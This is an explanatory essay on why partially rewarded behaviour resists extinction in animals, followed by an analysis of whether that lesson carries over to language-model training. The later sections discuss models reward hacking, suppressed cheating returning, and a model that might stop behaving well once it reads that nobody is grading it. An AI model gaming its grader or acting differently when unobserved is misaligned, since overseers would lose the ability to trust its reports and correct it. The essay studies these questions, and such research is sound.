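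James and colleagues cite a study by Horsley and colleagues in which frequent gamblers took longer than occasional gamblers to stop responding after partial reinforcement. Years of gambling might have made them more persistent, or people who are slow to give up might be more likely to gamble often. Horsley and colleagues called the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling sparse.

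## Why partial reinforcement makes behavior persist

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Suppose an animal stops responding once a cue's strength falls below 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.2 on trials with and without food. The animal needs 11 trials without food to stop responding to a cue that food always followed (strength 1), but only 8 to stop responding to one that food followed half the time (strength 0.5).

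Unequal learning rates can't make the rule produce the effect, whatever their values, because the unreliable cue never starts extinction stronger than the reliable one and both cues lose the same share of their strength on each trial. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* points out that Rescorla and Wagner assumed faster learning on trials with food than on trials without it. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.05, for example, the unreliable cue settles around 0.8 instead of 0.5. Extinction then takes 45 trials for the reliable cue and 41 for the unreliable one.

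Gallistel (2012) argues in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* that if every unrewarded response weakened the behavior by a fixed share, an animal on a lean schedule should stop responding between rewards. At a learning rate of 0.2, a response strength of 1 falls to about 0.01 after 20 unrewarded responses. Yet animals on variable-ratio schedules respond steadily between rewards, even when rewards are rare. An explanation of the PREE must therefore give unrewarded trials some effect besides weakening the response.

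### Noticing that the rewards have stopped

Mowrer and Jones's idea that an animal persists until it can tell extinction from training fits the PREE well. A rat that has found food on every run encounters something new on its first empty run, while a rat used to empty runs needs a long series of them before anything seems unusual. The idea lacked an independent measure of how similar extinction is to training, but probability theory provides one when rewards come at random.

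Suppose food has followed a cue with probability p on each trial. The animal starts out giving a probability of 0.05 to the possibility that the food has now stopped for good, and then n trials pass without food. If the food has stopped, such a run is certain. If it hasn't, the run has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule:

P(food has stopped) = 0.05 ÷ [0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

This passes one half once (1 − p)ⁿ falls below 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19.

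| How often food used to come | Unrewarded trials until belief passes one half | Rewards the animal would have expected in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of trials | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% of trials | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10% of trials | 28 | 2.8 |

An animal used to food on 90% of trials raises its estimate of the probability that food has stopped from 0.05 to 0.34 after one empty trial and to 0.84 after two. An animal used to food on 10% of trials is still just below 0.5 after 27. The starting probability of 0.05 is arbitrary, but changing it doesn't change which animals take longer. If it is 0.01, the estimate passes 0.5 after 2, 7 and 44 empty trials for animals used to food on 90%, 50% and 10% of trials.

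The calculation assumes that the animal knows p exactly and that food either continues as before or stops completely. It also implies that an animal that has always received food should be certain after a single miss that the food has ended. Real animals don't stop responding that soon, so belief that the food has ended can be only part of what makes them quit.

Gallistel's own version compares two descriptions of the whole record of rewards, without assuming that the animal knows the old probability. The first description has a single, unchanging probability. The second has a probability before the change, a probability after it, and the trial on which the change happened. Because the second has three adjustable numbers, it can always be made to fit at least as well, even if nothing has changed. The Bayesian calculation corrects for this by spreading the prior probability over all the values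 those numbers could take, so that each combination starts with little. It therefore favors the second description only if that description fits the record much better. Gallistel adds that a longer record should also make an animal more ready to believe that a change has occurred, since there has been more time for one.

In the last column of the table, the number of missed rewards needed to convince the animal levels off near 2.9 as rewards become rarer. If rewards come at random moments instead of on trials, the predicted number is the same at every reward rate. With r rewards a minute, the chance of none in t minutes is e^(−rt), and the animal's belief that rewards have stopped passes one half when rt, the expected number of missed rewards, exceeds the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9.

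This prediction fits well with data Gallistel shows from pigeons pecking at a signal for food. Training schedules ranged from food on every trial to food on one trial in ten. The number of trials to extinction rose in proportion to the number of trials per reward, so the number of missed rewards before extinction stayed about constant. Mowrer and Jones's similarity argument predicts that leaner schedules produce more persistence, but not how much more.

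But if persistence depended only on how similar two situations are, an animal that first meets a cue without food should find it harder to notice a change to occasional food than a change to food every time. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, tested this and found that earlier exposure to the absence of reward had no effect on how fast animals learned under either schedule. The Bayesian version fits this result better than the similarity version. After a long period without food, one pellet is strong evidence of a change, whereas one missing pellet is weak evidence for an animal used to missing half of them.

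Gershman and colleagues also use their latent-cause model to predict how much the response will return after extinction. If partial reinforcement makes a rat treat extinction as a continuation of training, the trials without food should change what it learned in training, so the response should return less after a delay or an extra reward. There would be no reason to expect this if partial reinforcement only made the rat persist for longer.

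### Frustration and the memory of unrewarded trials

Amsel applied his theory of frustration to the PREE. A partially rewarded rat first learns to expect food in the goal box. When it then finds the box empty, it is frustrated, and on later runs it begins to anticipate frustration before it reaches the box. Some of those runs end in food, so the rat learns to keep running while it anticipates frustration. A continuously rewarded rat hasn't learned this, so when extinction begins and it is frustrated for the first time, it responds by avoiding the goal box.

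Experiments give good reason to think that missing an expected reward has an emotional effect. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, describe a 1928 experiment from Edward Tolman's laboratory in which monkeys expected a banana and found lettuce. They normally accepted lettuce, but this time they refused it and sometimes reacted aggressively toward the experimenter. Such results support the first step of Amsel's theory, but they don't show that an animal can learn to treat frustration as a signal to continue.

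E. J. Capaldi, another American psychologist, proposed a similar mechanism that doesn't involve emotion. In his sequential theory, an animal starts each trial remembering how the last one ended. When a rewarded trial follows an unrewarded one, the animal gets food while remembering that the last trial had none, so that memory becomes a signal for food. During extinction, the partially rewarded animal starts almost every trial with this memory, so it keeps responding. A continuously rewarded animal has this memory for the first time during extinction, so it hasn't learned to associate it with food.

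Capaldi's theory therefore makes the order of trials important. Suppose two rats each get three rewarded and three unrewarded runs a day. One alternates between them, starting with an unrewarded run, and the other gets all its rewarded runs first. The alternating rat finds food right after an unrewarded run three times a day. The other never does, though it might still remember the last unrewarded run when it finds food the next morning. On Capaldi's theory, the alternating rat should persist longer, although both were rewarded on half their runs.

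Capaldi's and Amsel's theories differ on whether unrewarded trials at the very start of training make behavior more persistent. Green and colleagues explain that Amsel's term, frustrative nonreward, served to distinguish the loss of an expected reward from the plain absence of one. A rat that has never found food in the alley doesn't expect any, so on Amsel's theory its first few unrewarded runs shouldn't frustrate it or add to its persistence. On Capaldi's theory they should add to its persistence, because the rat can still remember them on its first rewarded run.

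The time between trials also matters. Papini and colleagues note that when trials follow each other closely, traces of the last reward may still be present on the next trial. A partially rewarded animal learns to respond with and without these traces, so their absence in extinction disturbs it less. This could be why toads show the effect only with short gaps between trials, but it can't explain the effect in pigeons that run once a day. Explaining their persistence requires either a memory that lasts overnight or an expectation of frustration that the alley itself brings back.

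A 1999 experiment by Robert Rescorla is a problem for both theories. He trained pigeons with partially and continuously rewarded cues mixed together in the same sessions, so a continuously rewarded cue often came right after an unrewarded trial with another cue. The bird then got food while it was presumably still frustrated or still remembered going without. Frustration or memory should therefore have kept it responding to both kinds of cue in extinction. The birds nevertheless persisted longer with the partially rewarded cues, and Seitz and colleagues list three later reports of the same result in rats.

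Their own explanation ties the lesson of an unrewarded trial to a particular cue and response. In their model, each rewarded response strengthens a tendency to respond to the cue, and each unrewarded response strengthens a separate tendency not to. The tendency not to respond grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

change in inhibition = learning rate × (1 − inhibition)

A partially rewarded cue has already acquired much of its inhibition when extinction begins, so each further unrewarded peck adds little. A continuously rewarded cue starts with no inhibition, so its inhibition grows fast. At a learning rate of 0.2, for example, an unrewarded peck adds 0.2 to an inhibition of zero but only 0.08 to an inhibition of 0.6.

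Seitz and colleagues tested this by preventing some of the unrewarded pecks. Their pigeons saw colored rectangles on a monitor and could earn food by pecking a white circle. Two of the colors brought food on 25% of trials. With one of these, the circle appeared on every trial. With the other, it was missing on unrewarded trials, so the birds saw the color but couldn't peck the circle. The pigeons showed the PREE only with the color for which the circle had always appeared, as the model predicts.

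But the discrimination account also predicts this result. Whenever the circle had appeared with the other color, pecking had brought food. In extinction the circle appeared and pecking brought nothing, a change as abrupt as the end of continuous reinforcement. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the model. The inhibition keeps growing as long as some pecks go unrewarded, so with enough training an animal should stop responding to a partially rewarded cue even though the rewards continue, but animals don't appear to do that.

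### Behavioral momentum

John Nevin's theory of behavioral momentum compares responding to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to disruption as its mass. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) argue that the rate depends mainly on the relation between the response and the reward, while resistance depends mainly on how much reward comes while a signal is present. They add that observing a behavior doesn't reveal how resistant it is until something disrupts it.

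In one of Nevin's experiments, pigeons earned about 60 rewards an hour under one signal and 20 an hour under another. He then disrupted their pecking by giving them food during the pauses between signals. The birds pecked less under both signals, but their pecking always fell by a smaller proportion under the signal that had brought more food.

Taken alone, this principle implies the reverse of the PREE, because continuous reinforcement provides more rewards. Nevin's added assumption, that the end of continuous reward is especially disruptive, is built into the theory's formula for extinction. With commonly used values filled in, it is:

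log₁₀(response rate after t sessions ÷ starting rate) = −t × (1 + 0.001 × r) ÷ √r

Here r is the number of rewards per hour of the signal during training. The 1 represents the disruption from breaking the link between response and reward, and 0.001 × r represents the change in the animal's situation when the rewards themselves disappear. Dividing by √r slows the decline after richer training.

The formula predicts that after five sessions of extinction, an animal trained at 60 rewards an hour will respond at 21% of its starting rate, and one trained at 20 an hour at 7%. The predicted decline is slowest at 1,000 rewards an hour. Above that rate, disruption grows faster than resistance, which produces a PREE. For example, if each trial lasts one second, rewarding every trial gives 3,600 rewards an hour and rewarding half of them gives 1,800. After five sessions, the formula predicts that 41%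 of responding will remain if every trial was rewarded and 47% if half were.

With ten-second trials, the rates are 360 and 180 rewards an hour, and the same values produce the reverse of the PREE. Rats do show the PREE with cues of about that length, so the value must be larger than 0.001 for the theory to cover them. Being able to adjust the value makes it easier to fit the theory to known results than to predict new ones.

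The theory makes a distinctive prediction about missed rewards. If each session includes an hour of the signal, an animal trained at 60 rewards an hour should take 2.2 sessions to fall to half its starting response rate, missing about 132 rewards. An animal trained at 20 an hour should take 1.3 sessions and miss about 26. Nevin (2012) found that the number of missed rewards rose with the reward rate in all the data he reviewed, which conflicts with the constant number that Gallistel reports. The disagreement may depend on the procedure, because Nevin measured the point at which responding had halved, and the effect of reward rate also depends on whether schedules alternate or are used alone. But a change-detection account gives no obvious reason why the procedure should make such a difference.

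### Reward per trial or reward per second

Gallistel and John Gibbon had earlier proposed that an animal keeps track of time instead of trials. In their rate estimation theory, it adds up its time in the presence of a cue and the rewards it has received to learn the average cue time per reward. During extinction, it compares the time since the last reward with this average and gives up when the ratio becomes too large. For example, a rat that gives up after three times the usual wait would stop after a minute if food had come once per 20 seconds of the cue, and after two minutes if partial reinforcement had raised the average to 40 seconds.

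The theory treats the start of responding similarly. In an example from Gottlieb, the reward rate during the cue is one per 30 seconds, which is 30 times the comparison rate of one per 900 seconds. The animal starts responding if this ratio exceeds a threshold. Removing half the rewards halves both rates and leaves the ratio unchanged, so partial reinforcement shouldn't increase the number of rewards an animal needs to start responding. Gallistel cites several laboratories that found this, including Gottlieb's, though Gottlieb concluded in one article that his results generally supported associative theories.

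Ordinary partial reinforcement lowers both the probability of a reward on each trial and the number of rewards per second of the cue, but an experimenter can separate the two by changing the length of the cue. A 20-second cue with food on every presentation and a 10-second cue with food on half its presentations both bring one reward per 20 seconds of cue time. If animals count time, extinction should take the same amount of cue time after both. If they count trials, they should respond for more trials after the half-rewarded cue.

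Bouton, Woods and Todd (2014), in *Separation of time-based and trial-based accounts of the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, made such a comparison in rats. The partially and continuously rewarded rats had learned to expect food after equal amounts of cue time, but the PREE still occurred. In a second experiment, they let trials and cue time build up at different rates during extinction, and the results again favored the trial-based account.

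*Extinction of Pavlovian conditioning* (Chan and Harris, 2017) varied how the partially rewarded cue was presented during extinction. If rats need more evidence to give up on a partially rewarded cue, extra evidence should remove the difference, and the kind of evidence that works should show what the rats are counting. Presenting the cue more often overcame the PREE, but adding the same total time by making each presentation longer did not. A purely time-based theory predicts that ten presentations of 20 seconds will have the same effect as twenty of 10 seconds.

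In other rats, the number of trials before responding began to decline depended closely on how often food had followed the cue. Rats that had received food on a third of the cue's presentations took about three times as many trials to begin their decline as rats that had always received it, and rats that had received it on a fifth took about five times as many. This is the proportional relation that Gallistel describes, but counted in trials. A change-detection account can easily explain it, because such an account works with either a probability per trial or a rate per second. The rat results are a problem for rate estimation in particular, not for the idea that animals detect a change.

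In *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019) varied the number of pellets instead of the length of the cue. One cue always brought one pellet and another always brought two. The two-pellet cue had twice the reward rate, so on a rate-based account the end of its rewards should have been easier to notice. The rats showed no reliable difference in extinction between the two cues, although they showed the usual PREE with a cue that brought food on half its trials.

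Harris and colleagues then asked whether persistence depends on a cue's own history of reward or on what the rat has learned on unrewarded trials. They trained rats with a cue A, sometimes alone and sometimes together with a cue X. When food had always followed A alone but only sometimes followed AX, the rats persisted longer with AX than with A alone. When food had always followed AX but only sometimes followed A alone, they persisted equally with both.

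The rats seem to have attached what they learned on unrewarded trials to the cues that were present. When those trials included X, this learning stayed mostly with X and had little effect on how the rats responded to A alone. When the trials involved only A, it also applied to AX, because A was part of AX. If persistence had depended only on each arrangement's own history of reward, responding to the partially rewarded one should have lasted longer in both experiments. The results also make it hard to explain the PREE purely by how noticeable the change was, since AX had always been followed by food and the loss of that food was just as abrupt. Learning tied to particular cues also fits Rescorla's finding that pigeons can be persistent with one cue and not with another in the same session.

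### Why mice seem to differ

Sanderson, Austen and two colleagues at Durham University and elsewhere have since failed to find the effect in mice. In one experiment in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement*, 31 mice learned that a sound signaled a sucrose pellet. For 15 mice, the sound lasted 20 seconds on average and always brought a pellet. For the other 16, it lasted 10 seconds on average and brought a pellet half the time. Both groups received the same number of pellets and the same total exposure to the sound, and they learned equally well. The researchers then stopped the pellets after this first sound but continued to give food after a second sound, so that the mice wouldn't lose interest in the food tray altogether.

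The two groups stopped responding at about the same speed. This is only mild evidence of no difference, since the data were roughly twice as likely if the schedule had no effect as if it had one. In another experiment, 16 mice each learned about both kinds of cue, and the data were at least three times as likely if the schedule had no effect. Experiments with groups of this size could still have missed a small PREE.

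The mice had evidently learned how often each kind of cue brought food. When a cue ended without a pellet, they poked their heads into the food tray more often over the next ten seconds if that cue had always brought one. In the first experiment this difference was clear only in the first session of extinction. This bears on Harris's argument that extinction depends on trials because an animal can tell that no food is coming only when a trial ends. The mice apparently noticed the missing food at the end of the trial and had expected it more after some cues than others, but this didn't change how fast they stopped responding during the cue.

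Sanderson and colleagues offer a second explanation for the extra visits to the tray. Food always arrived as the cue ended, so the mice may have treated the end of the cue as a separate signal. The end of the always-rewarded cue would have had a higher reward rate, even though the cues themselves were matched for reward rate. The mice would then need to track only rates, without separately recording how often a trial ended in food.

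These experiments suggest that the probability of reward per trial doesn't control extinction in mice. They don't establish that the reward rate does, because Sanderson and colleagues never gave the mice cues with different rates and the same probability. Earlier experiments that found a PREE in mice running down an alley or freezing at a cue for shock didn't match the reward rate, so their results are compatible with a time-based explanation. But *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports that partial reinforcement made no difference to fear extinction in C57BL/6J mice, the inbred strain Sanderson and colleagues used. Strain may partly explain the conflicting results. Testing this would require rats and several strains of mice in the same apparatus, with and without matched rates.

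### Unresolved conflicts

No theory easily explains why an animal given both schedules sometimes persists longer with the partially rewarded signal and sometimes with the continuously rewarded one. In *Affective–associative two-process theory*, Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) simulated one experiment with each result. In the first, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard one of two sounds and had to choose the lever that went with it. The correct choice always brought food after one sound but only half the time after the other, and the rats showed the ordinary PREE.

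In the second experiment, by Svartdal, people watched a computer display a sequence of two buttons and had to press the opposite sequence. A color signaled whether the computer would confirm correct answers more or less often, but the rule was the same for both colors. Here people persisted longer under the color that had brought more frequent confirmation.

In the model by Lowe and colleagues, an animal can learn to expect that a reward will be missing and use that expectation to choose a response. During training, Kruse and Overmier's rats could expect missing food only after the partially rewarded sound, so they came to associate this expectation with that sound's lever. In extinction they expected missing food after both sounds, which pushed them toward that lever each time. They stayed correct after the partially rewarded sound but made errors after the other. Svartdal's participants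 used one rule for both colors, so expecting no reward couldn't favor one color's answer over the other's.

This is an ingenious solution, but Lowe and colleagues built the model to reproduce these two results. It doesn't obviously explain why the rats that Harris and colleagues tested still showed the PREE, since they responded to every cue in the same way, by visiting the food tray. Svartdal himself suggested that experience with each schedule shifts persistence under the other toward its own level, though Lowe and colleagues point out that the mechanism is unclear.

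Whether to count trials or time isn't entirely settled in rats either. In the Sydney thesis, food continued during extinction at a much lower rate than before, and the PREE still appeared. The thesis concludes that animals learn both what usually happens on a trial and how long they usually wait for a reward, and that neither purely trial-based nor purely time-based theories can explain this.

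## The argument from animal extinction to gradient training

On 17 December 2025, a biologist with 20 years' experience of training rats and mice posted *Alignment Fine-Tuning* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post, written under the pseudonym foodforthought, applies the animal findings to language models in unusual detail. It draws six lessons, the last of them about extinction, for the stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave.

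### Fading, suppression and intermittent reward

According to the post, one of the biggest problems in animal training is that animals gradually unlearn what nobody reinforces anymore. A puppy learns not to jump up on people, nobody enforces this at home, and the dog goes back to jumping. Applied to models, this gives what might be called the fading argument:

1. A learned behavior declines once its reinforcement stops.
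2. Reward in gradient training works enough like reinforcement for the same to be true of a model's dispositions.
3. At some point, such as the model's release, developers stop rewarding good conduct.
4. Good conduct will therefore fade unless someone keeps rewarding it.

foodforthought first wrote the post in the belief that released models keep changing their weights in response to each user's feedback. Early readers pointed out that this isn't common, and the author corrected the post. It now recommends continued training against extinction only if, and to the extent that, users' feedback changes the weights.

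The suppression argument is about bad conduct and starts from the return of extinguished responses. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, count such relapses among the "paradoxes" of laboratory research. The argument then runs:

1. Extinction hides a response without erasing what the animal learned.
2. Training a model out of a bad habit resembles extinction.
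3. The habit is therefore still in the weights and may return when circumstances change.

Many people reach this conclusion without mentioning animals. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, an explainer for customers, calls this kind of training "a thin layer of censorship atop the base model's core tendencies". The forum post *Is suppressing AI anti-patterns making them more dangerous* predicts that prompts written to defeat a model's safety training will strongly activate the suppressed patterns and only weakly activate anything that corrects them.

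Parts of the intermittent-reward argument are easier to find than the whole. The full argument would be that animals persist longer after partial reinforcement, that reward in gradient training acts as a reinforcement schedule, and that a disposition will therefore last longer if it was rewarded only sometimes. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* comes close to making this argument. It recommends training models in varied settings, "sometimes with and sometimes without reinforcements", and says that animals must be overtrained and gradually weaned off rewards for a behavior to last without them. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a theory about how trained systems acquire values, also connects reinforcement schedules with learned values, but in much more general terms.

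The same reasoning would suggest that cheating could be harder to extinguish if a grader rewards it only occasionally. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* asks why models still earn reward by exploiting flaws in tasks or their graders (reward hacking), even though the share of flawed training tasks is probably falling. A reader who knows the animal research might propose the PREE as the answer, though the post doesn't.

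The fading and suppression arguments are in tension, because the first implies that trained behavior disappears and the second that it survives. Their defenders can reply that good conduct is usually learned last, on top of habits the model picked up from a huge amount of text, and that later learning may be more fragile. But that reply doesn't work for cheating that a model learned late, during reinforcement learning, because by the same reasoning the cheating should fade easily too.

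### What reward does to a network

All three arguments assume that reward does roughly the same thing to a model as food does to a rat. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of foodforthought's post, argued against a related assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward in policy gradient training is a number that scales a change in the weights, rather than something the model receives and learns to want. The change makes the computations that led to the reward more likely to occur again in similar situations.

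In one of his examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot won't necessarily start wanting someone to press the button, because thoughts about the button didn't help it earn the earlier rewards.

The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, another pseudonymous writer, disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The best argument for that view is that a capable model can predict what its grader will score highly. A model that acts on these predictions should earn more reward than one that simply tries to do the task, so training should strengthen that behavior. Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, because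 language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

The disagreement matters for extinction. On Turner's view, a model may continue a behavior after the rewards stop because it never acted to get them, like the rats that pressed a lever out of habit, whether or not they still liked the pellets. A model that does act to get reward might stop as soon as it reads that nobody is grading it, and start again when it reads that grading has resumed. In that case, its behavior would change while its weights stayed fixed. Whether missing rewards change the weights depends on the update rule, and both sides can agree on that.

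### Frozen weights

A rat can't avoid learning from an empty food tray. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it, so after that the model learns nothing from a missing reward. While its weights are frozen, its dispositions neither extinguish nor strengthen, although the text it reads can still affect what it does.

Developers could also freeze some weights on purpose. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses pausing the updates that shape an AI's desires, so that the AI doesn't adapt too closely to flaws in its reward. The post describes the simplest version, stopping all such updates after a set time, as too crude. It also warns of path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order in which the AI learned things.

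The best defense of the fading argument is that developers seldom stop training for long. They might teach a model to be honest, then train it for weeks on programming tasks that never directly reward honesty, and later build the next version from that model. During those weeks, honesty no longer earns reward but the weights keep changing. What happens to the model's honesty depends on what the programming tasks do reward.

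### When nothing pays

In the earlier case of a model that chooses between two actions, X is the trained response and Y is the alternative. If p is the probability of X, a policy gradient changes θ, the log-odds of X, by an average of η × p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose X used to earn a reward of 1 and Y nothing, and training has raised p to 0.9. If neither response now earns anything, the difference in reward is zero, so the average change in p is zero, and the model keeps choosing X nine times out of ten however long training continues. The same happens if both responses earn 1. Hammond's rats, by contrast, stopped pressing when they got as much food without pressing as with it.

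Subtracting a baseline doesn't give the model an average tendency toward Y, even though the resulting advantage looks just like a prediction error. If the baseline is still 0.9, every unrewarded attempt has an advantage of −0.9. With η left out, choosing X then lowers θ by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and choosing Y raises it by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The model chooses X nine times as often, so the two effects cancel on average, though θ can still drift up or down by chance in a single run.

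This is a serious objection to the fading argument, whose main premise is that behavior weakens without reward. The puppy is also a poor example of that premise. A dog that jumps up at home presumably gets attention for it, so jumping up is rewarded more than good behavior is.

### When the alternative pays

If Y now earns 1 and X earns nothing, the average change in θ is −p(1 − p), again leaving out η. This is −0.09 at p = 0.9 but only about −0.001 at p = 0.999, where the model tries Y about once in a thousand attempts. With groups of eight attempts, more than 99% of the groups then contain only X, so all their attempts earn the same and θ doesn't change. The dogs that kept jumping after the experimenters had disconnected the shock were in a similar position, since they never waited to find out what would happen if they didn't jump.

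Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the developers supply the answers. Each example of Y changes θ by −η × p, so the change is largest when the model is most likely to produce X. The table shows roughly how many updates bring the probability of X down to 50% with η = 0.1.

| Starting probability of X | Reinforcement learning, only Y pays | Supervised examples of Y |
|---|---|---|
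| 90% | 130 | 31 |
| 99% | 1,080 | 56 |
| 99.9% | 10,100 | 79 |

How long a disposition lasts therefore depends heavily on the kind of training that opposes it. Under reinforcement learning, a well-established response can last a very long time, though for a reason unrelated to how rats behave. More training and larger rewards both make the response last longer, whereas both seem to speed up extinction in rats that were rewarded every time.

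### When the behavior never comes up

A behavior can also stop earning reward because the model never gets a chance to produce it. Suppose a coding model cheats only when it can see the test file, and the developers hide the file in all later training. The model stops cheating immediately, but the grader never scores an attempt to cheat, so no update acts directly on what the model would do if it saw a test file again. Someone monitoring training would find no cheating and might mistake this for extinction.

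Discarding attempts can have a similar effect. If a program drops every attempt that a monitor flags as cheating and averages the reward over the rest, it compares honest attempts only with one another, so nothing pushes the model from cheating toward honesty. A penalty provides that push by reducing the reward for cheating. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking, found that penalties worked better than screening, though penalties based on inaccurate monitors did more harm to the model's coding.

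In supervised training, the corresponding change is to drop the examples of a behavior from the data. If the new data still include the same situations with other answers, each of those examples trains the model directly against the old behavior, but if the situations are gone too, nothing does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the first case. Fine-tuning on data that left out some rules of an artificial grammar made those rules less and less probable.

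### Terms that bring extinction back

Practical training adds terms that the simple formula leaves out:

- An entropy bonus rewards the model for varying its choices, so it pulls p toward one half even when nothing pays.
- A penalty for leaving a reference model, usually an earlier version of the model, pulls p back toward the probability that the earlier version gave to X.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a learned preference can fade if nothing renews it.
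- Shared weights let training on other tasks strengthen or weaken X, even if X never occurs in those tasks.

The penalty for leaving a reference model gives the fading argument its best support. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the model's reward for an answer is:

grader's score − β × (log probability under the model − log probability under the reference)

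Here β sets the strength of the penalty. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers such training in a setting with two actions. In that case the best policy has a simple form:

log-odds of X = log-odds under the reference + (score for X − score for Y) ÷ β

If the reference model chooses X 10% of the time, β is 0.2 and X scores one point more than Y, training raises the probability of X until it settles at about 94%. If the scores then become equal and training continues, the probability gradually returns to 10%. The response declines because the reward has stopped, as in the fading argument. But the outcome depends on which model the developers use as the reference. If they switch to the newly trained model, the same penalty keeps X at 94%.

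The penalty can also bring a suppressed behavior back. Suppose the reference model cheats half the time and the developers subtract one point for cheating. With the same β, cheating falls to less than 1%. If they stop subtracting the point and continue training, cheating climbs back toward 50%, although it never earns more than honesty. This return is also what we would expect under the suppression argument. But here the cause is the stored copy of the old model, which the training program uses at every step, so the trained weights need not have kept anything of the old behavior.

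### A learner that stores expected reward

Missing rewards have a more direct effect on a learner that stores what it expects from each action. *A primer on operant conditioning*, a post by foodforthought, describes animals this way. In its example, a hungry bird expects an orange-and-black butterfly to fill its stomach, an outcome valued at +1, while staying hungry is valued at −1. The bird eats the butterfly and retches, which is valued at −10. It now expects −10 from eating such a butterfly and leaves the next one alone.

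In a simple model of extinction, a learner stores an expected reward V for response X and expects no reward from response Y. Each time it tries X, it updates V by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, treating X as a single cue.

If the log-odds of choosing X are 4 × V, the learner chooses X 98% of the time at V = 1. If the reward then stops, V falls to 0.11 after ten tries at the earlier example's learning rate of 0.2, and the probability of choosing X falls to 61%. It continues toward 50%, and would fall further if X took some effort.

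This learner shows extinction because missing rewards lower a number that its choice depends on. In the policy gradient example, θ records how past rewards changed the model's preference, but it isn't an estimate of future reward, so a missing reward doesn't show that it is wrong.

A defender of the animal analogy can answer that many policy gradient programs do store expected rewards, in a second network that provides the baseline, but in the simple case that network can be completely wrong without changing the average update. A better answer is that the model may form predictions of its own. *peligrietzer's shortform* includes the suggestion that updates from an agent's predictions can "outpace" those of the basic reward algorithm, because they alter what the algorithm has to work with. A language model that has learned to predict what a grader rewards, and chooses its actions accordingly,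 could behave much more like the bird. We would need experiments to tell whether a particular model does this, because it doesn't follow from the use of reward in training.

### How a suppressed disposition could return

The suppression argument fails for the model with a single weight, because that model cannot retain a hidden disposition. If training lowers the probability of X from 98% to 2%, the resulting model is identical to one that started at 2%. It relearns X no faster than that model would learn it, and relearning begins slowly because p(1 − p) is only about 0.02.

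The best reply is that real networks have many weights. Even two are enough for a behavior to return in new surroundings. Suppose the log-odds of cheating are the sum of a general weight, which applies everywhere, and a weight for the current setting. Earlier rewards have raised the general weight to 4, so the model cheats 98% of the time. The developers now reward honesty in a new setting, whose weight starts at zero. The log-odds there depend equally on both weights, so each update changes both by the same amount.

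When the log-odds in that setting reach −4, each weight has fallen by 4, which leaves the general weight at 0 and the setting's weight at −4. The model then cheats less than 2% of the time in that setting, but in any other setting the log-odds are 0 and it cheats half the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the Rescorla–Wagner example, where an extinction box protected half of a tone's strength.

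So gradient training can produce something like renewal, but the example doesn't support the premise that the original learning survives intact, because cheating in other settings fell from 98% to 50%. Training in more settings would lower it much further. With ten settings trained equally, each with its own weight, the general weight ends at about −3.3, and the model cheats about 4% of the time in a setting it has never seen. foodforthought's advice to vary the circumstances of training therefore makes sense even without the comparison to dogs.

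Shared weights provide another reason to expect remnants. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that networks don't keep each capability in a separate module. The same learned structure supports many behaviors, so removing one completely means changing structure that the others use, and there is no reason to expect that to be easy. These remnants might let a model relearn a behavior quickly, and *Lost but not erased* (2026) looks for this effect in speech models that have switched languages. But a remnant that speeds relearning doesn't necessarily cause the behavior to return on its own.

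Spontaneous recovery is harder to transfer to AI models. Quirk's rats became more afraid over two weeks in their home cages, but a model's frozen weights don't change in two weeks, and the same input still produces the same probabilities. A defender of the suppression argument can reply that the inputs will change as users bring new kinds of tasks and developers connect the model to new tools. Bouton likewise explains spontaneous recovery in animals by the change in circumstances that time brings. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the return of the behavior a case of renewal, which developers can look for as soon as training ends by testing the model on unfamiliar inputs.

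foodforthought proposes a design in which time itself would matter. Each adjustable weight would be the sum of its value at release, a short-term change and a long-term change. The short-term change would respond quickly to a user's feedback and soon decay to zero, while the long-term one would build up and decay slowly. The purpose is to let a model adapt to its user without losing its original training.

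Suppose such a model's disposition toward a behavior has log-odds of 3 at release, and a user's feedback adds a short-term change of −5. The probability of the behavior drops from 95% to 12%, then returns to 95% as the short-term change decays, without any new training. This would be spontaneous recovery. It would be the intended result if the behavior was good conduct that the user had temporarily discouraged.

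### Why partial reward makes a response last less

A policy gradient leads to the opposite prediction from the intermittent-reward argument. If X earns 1 on a random half of its attempts and Y earns nothing, the average difference in reward is 0.5, compared with 1 if X were always rewarded. Each update therefore raises θ by half as much on average. The table shows what happens to a model that starts at 50%, gets 1,000 updates with η = 0.1, and is then rewarded only for Y.

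| How often X earns reward in training | Probability of X after 1,000 updates | Further updates until X is back at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 98.9% | 1,000 |
| Half the time | 97.7% | 500 |
| One time in ten | 86.5% | 100 |

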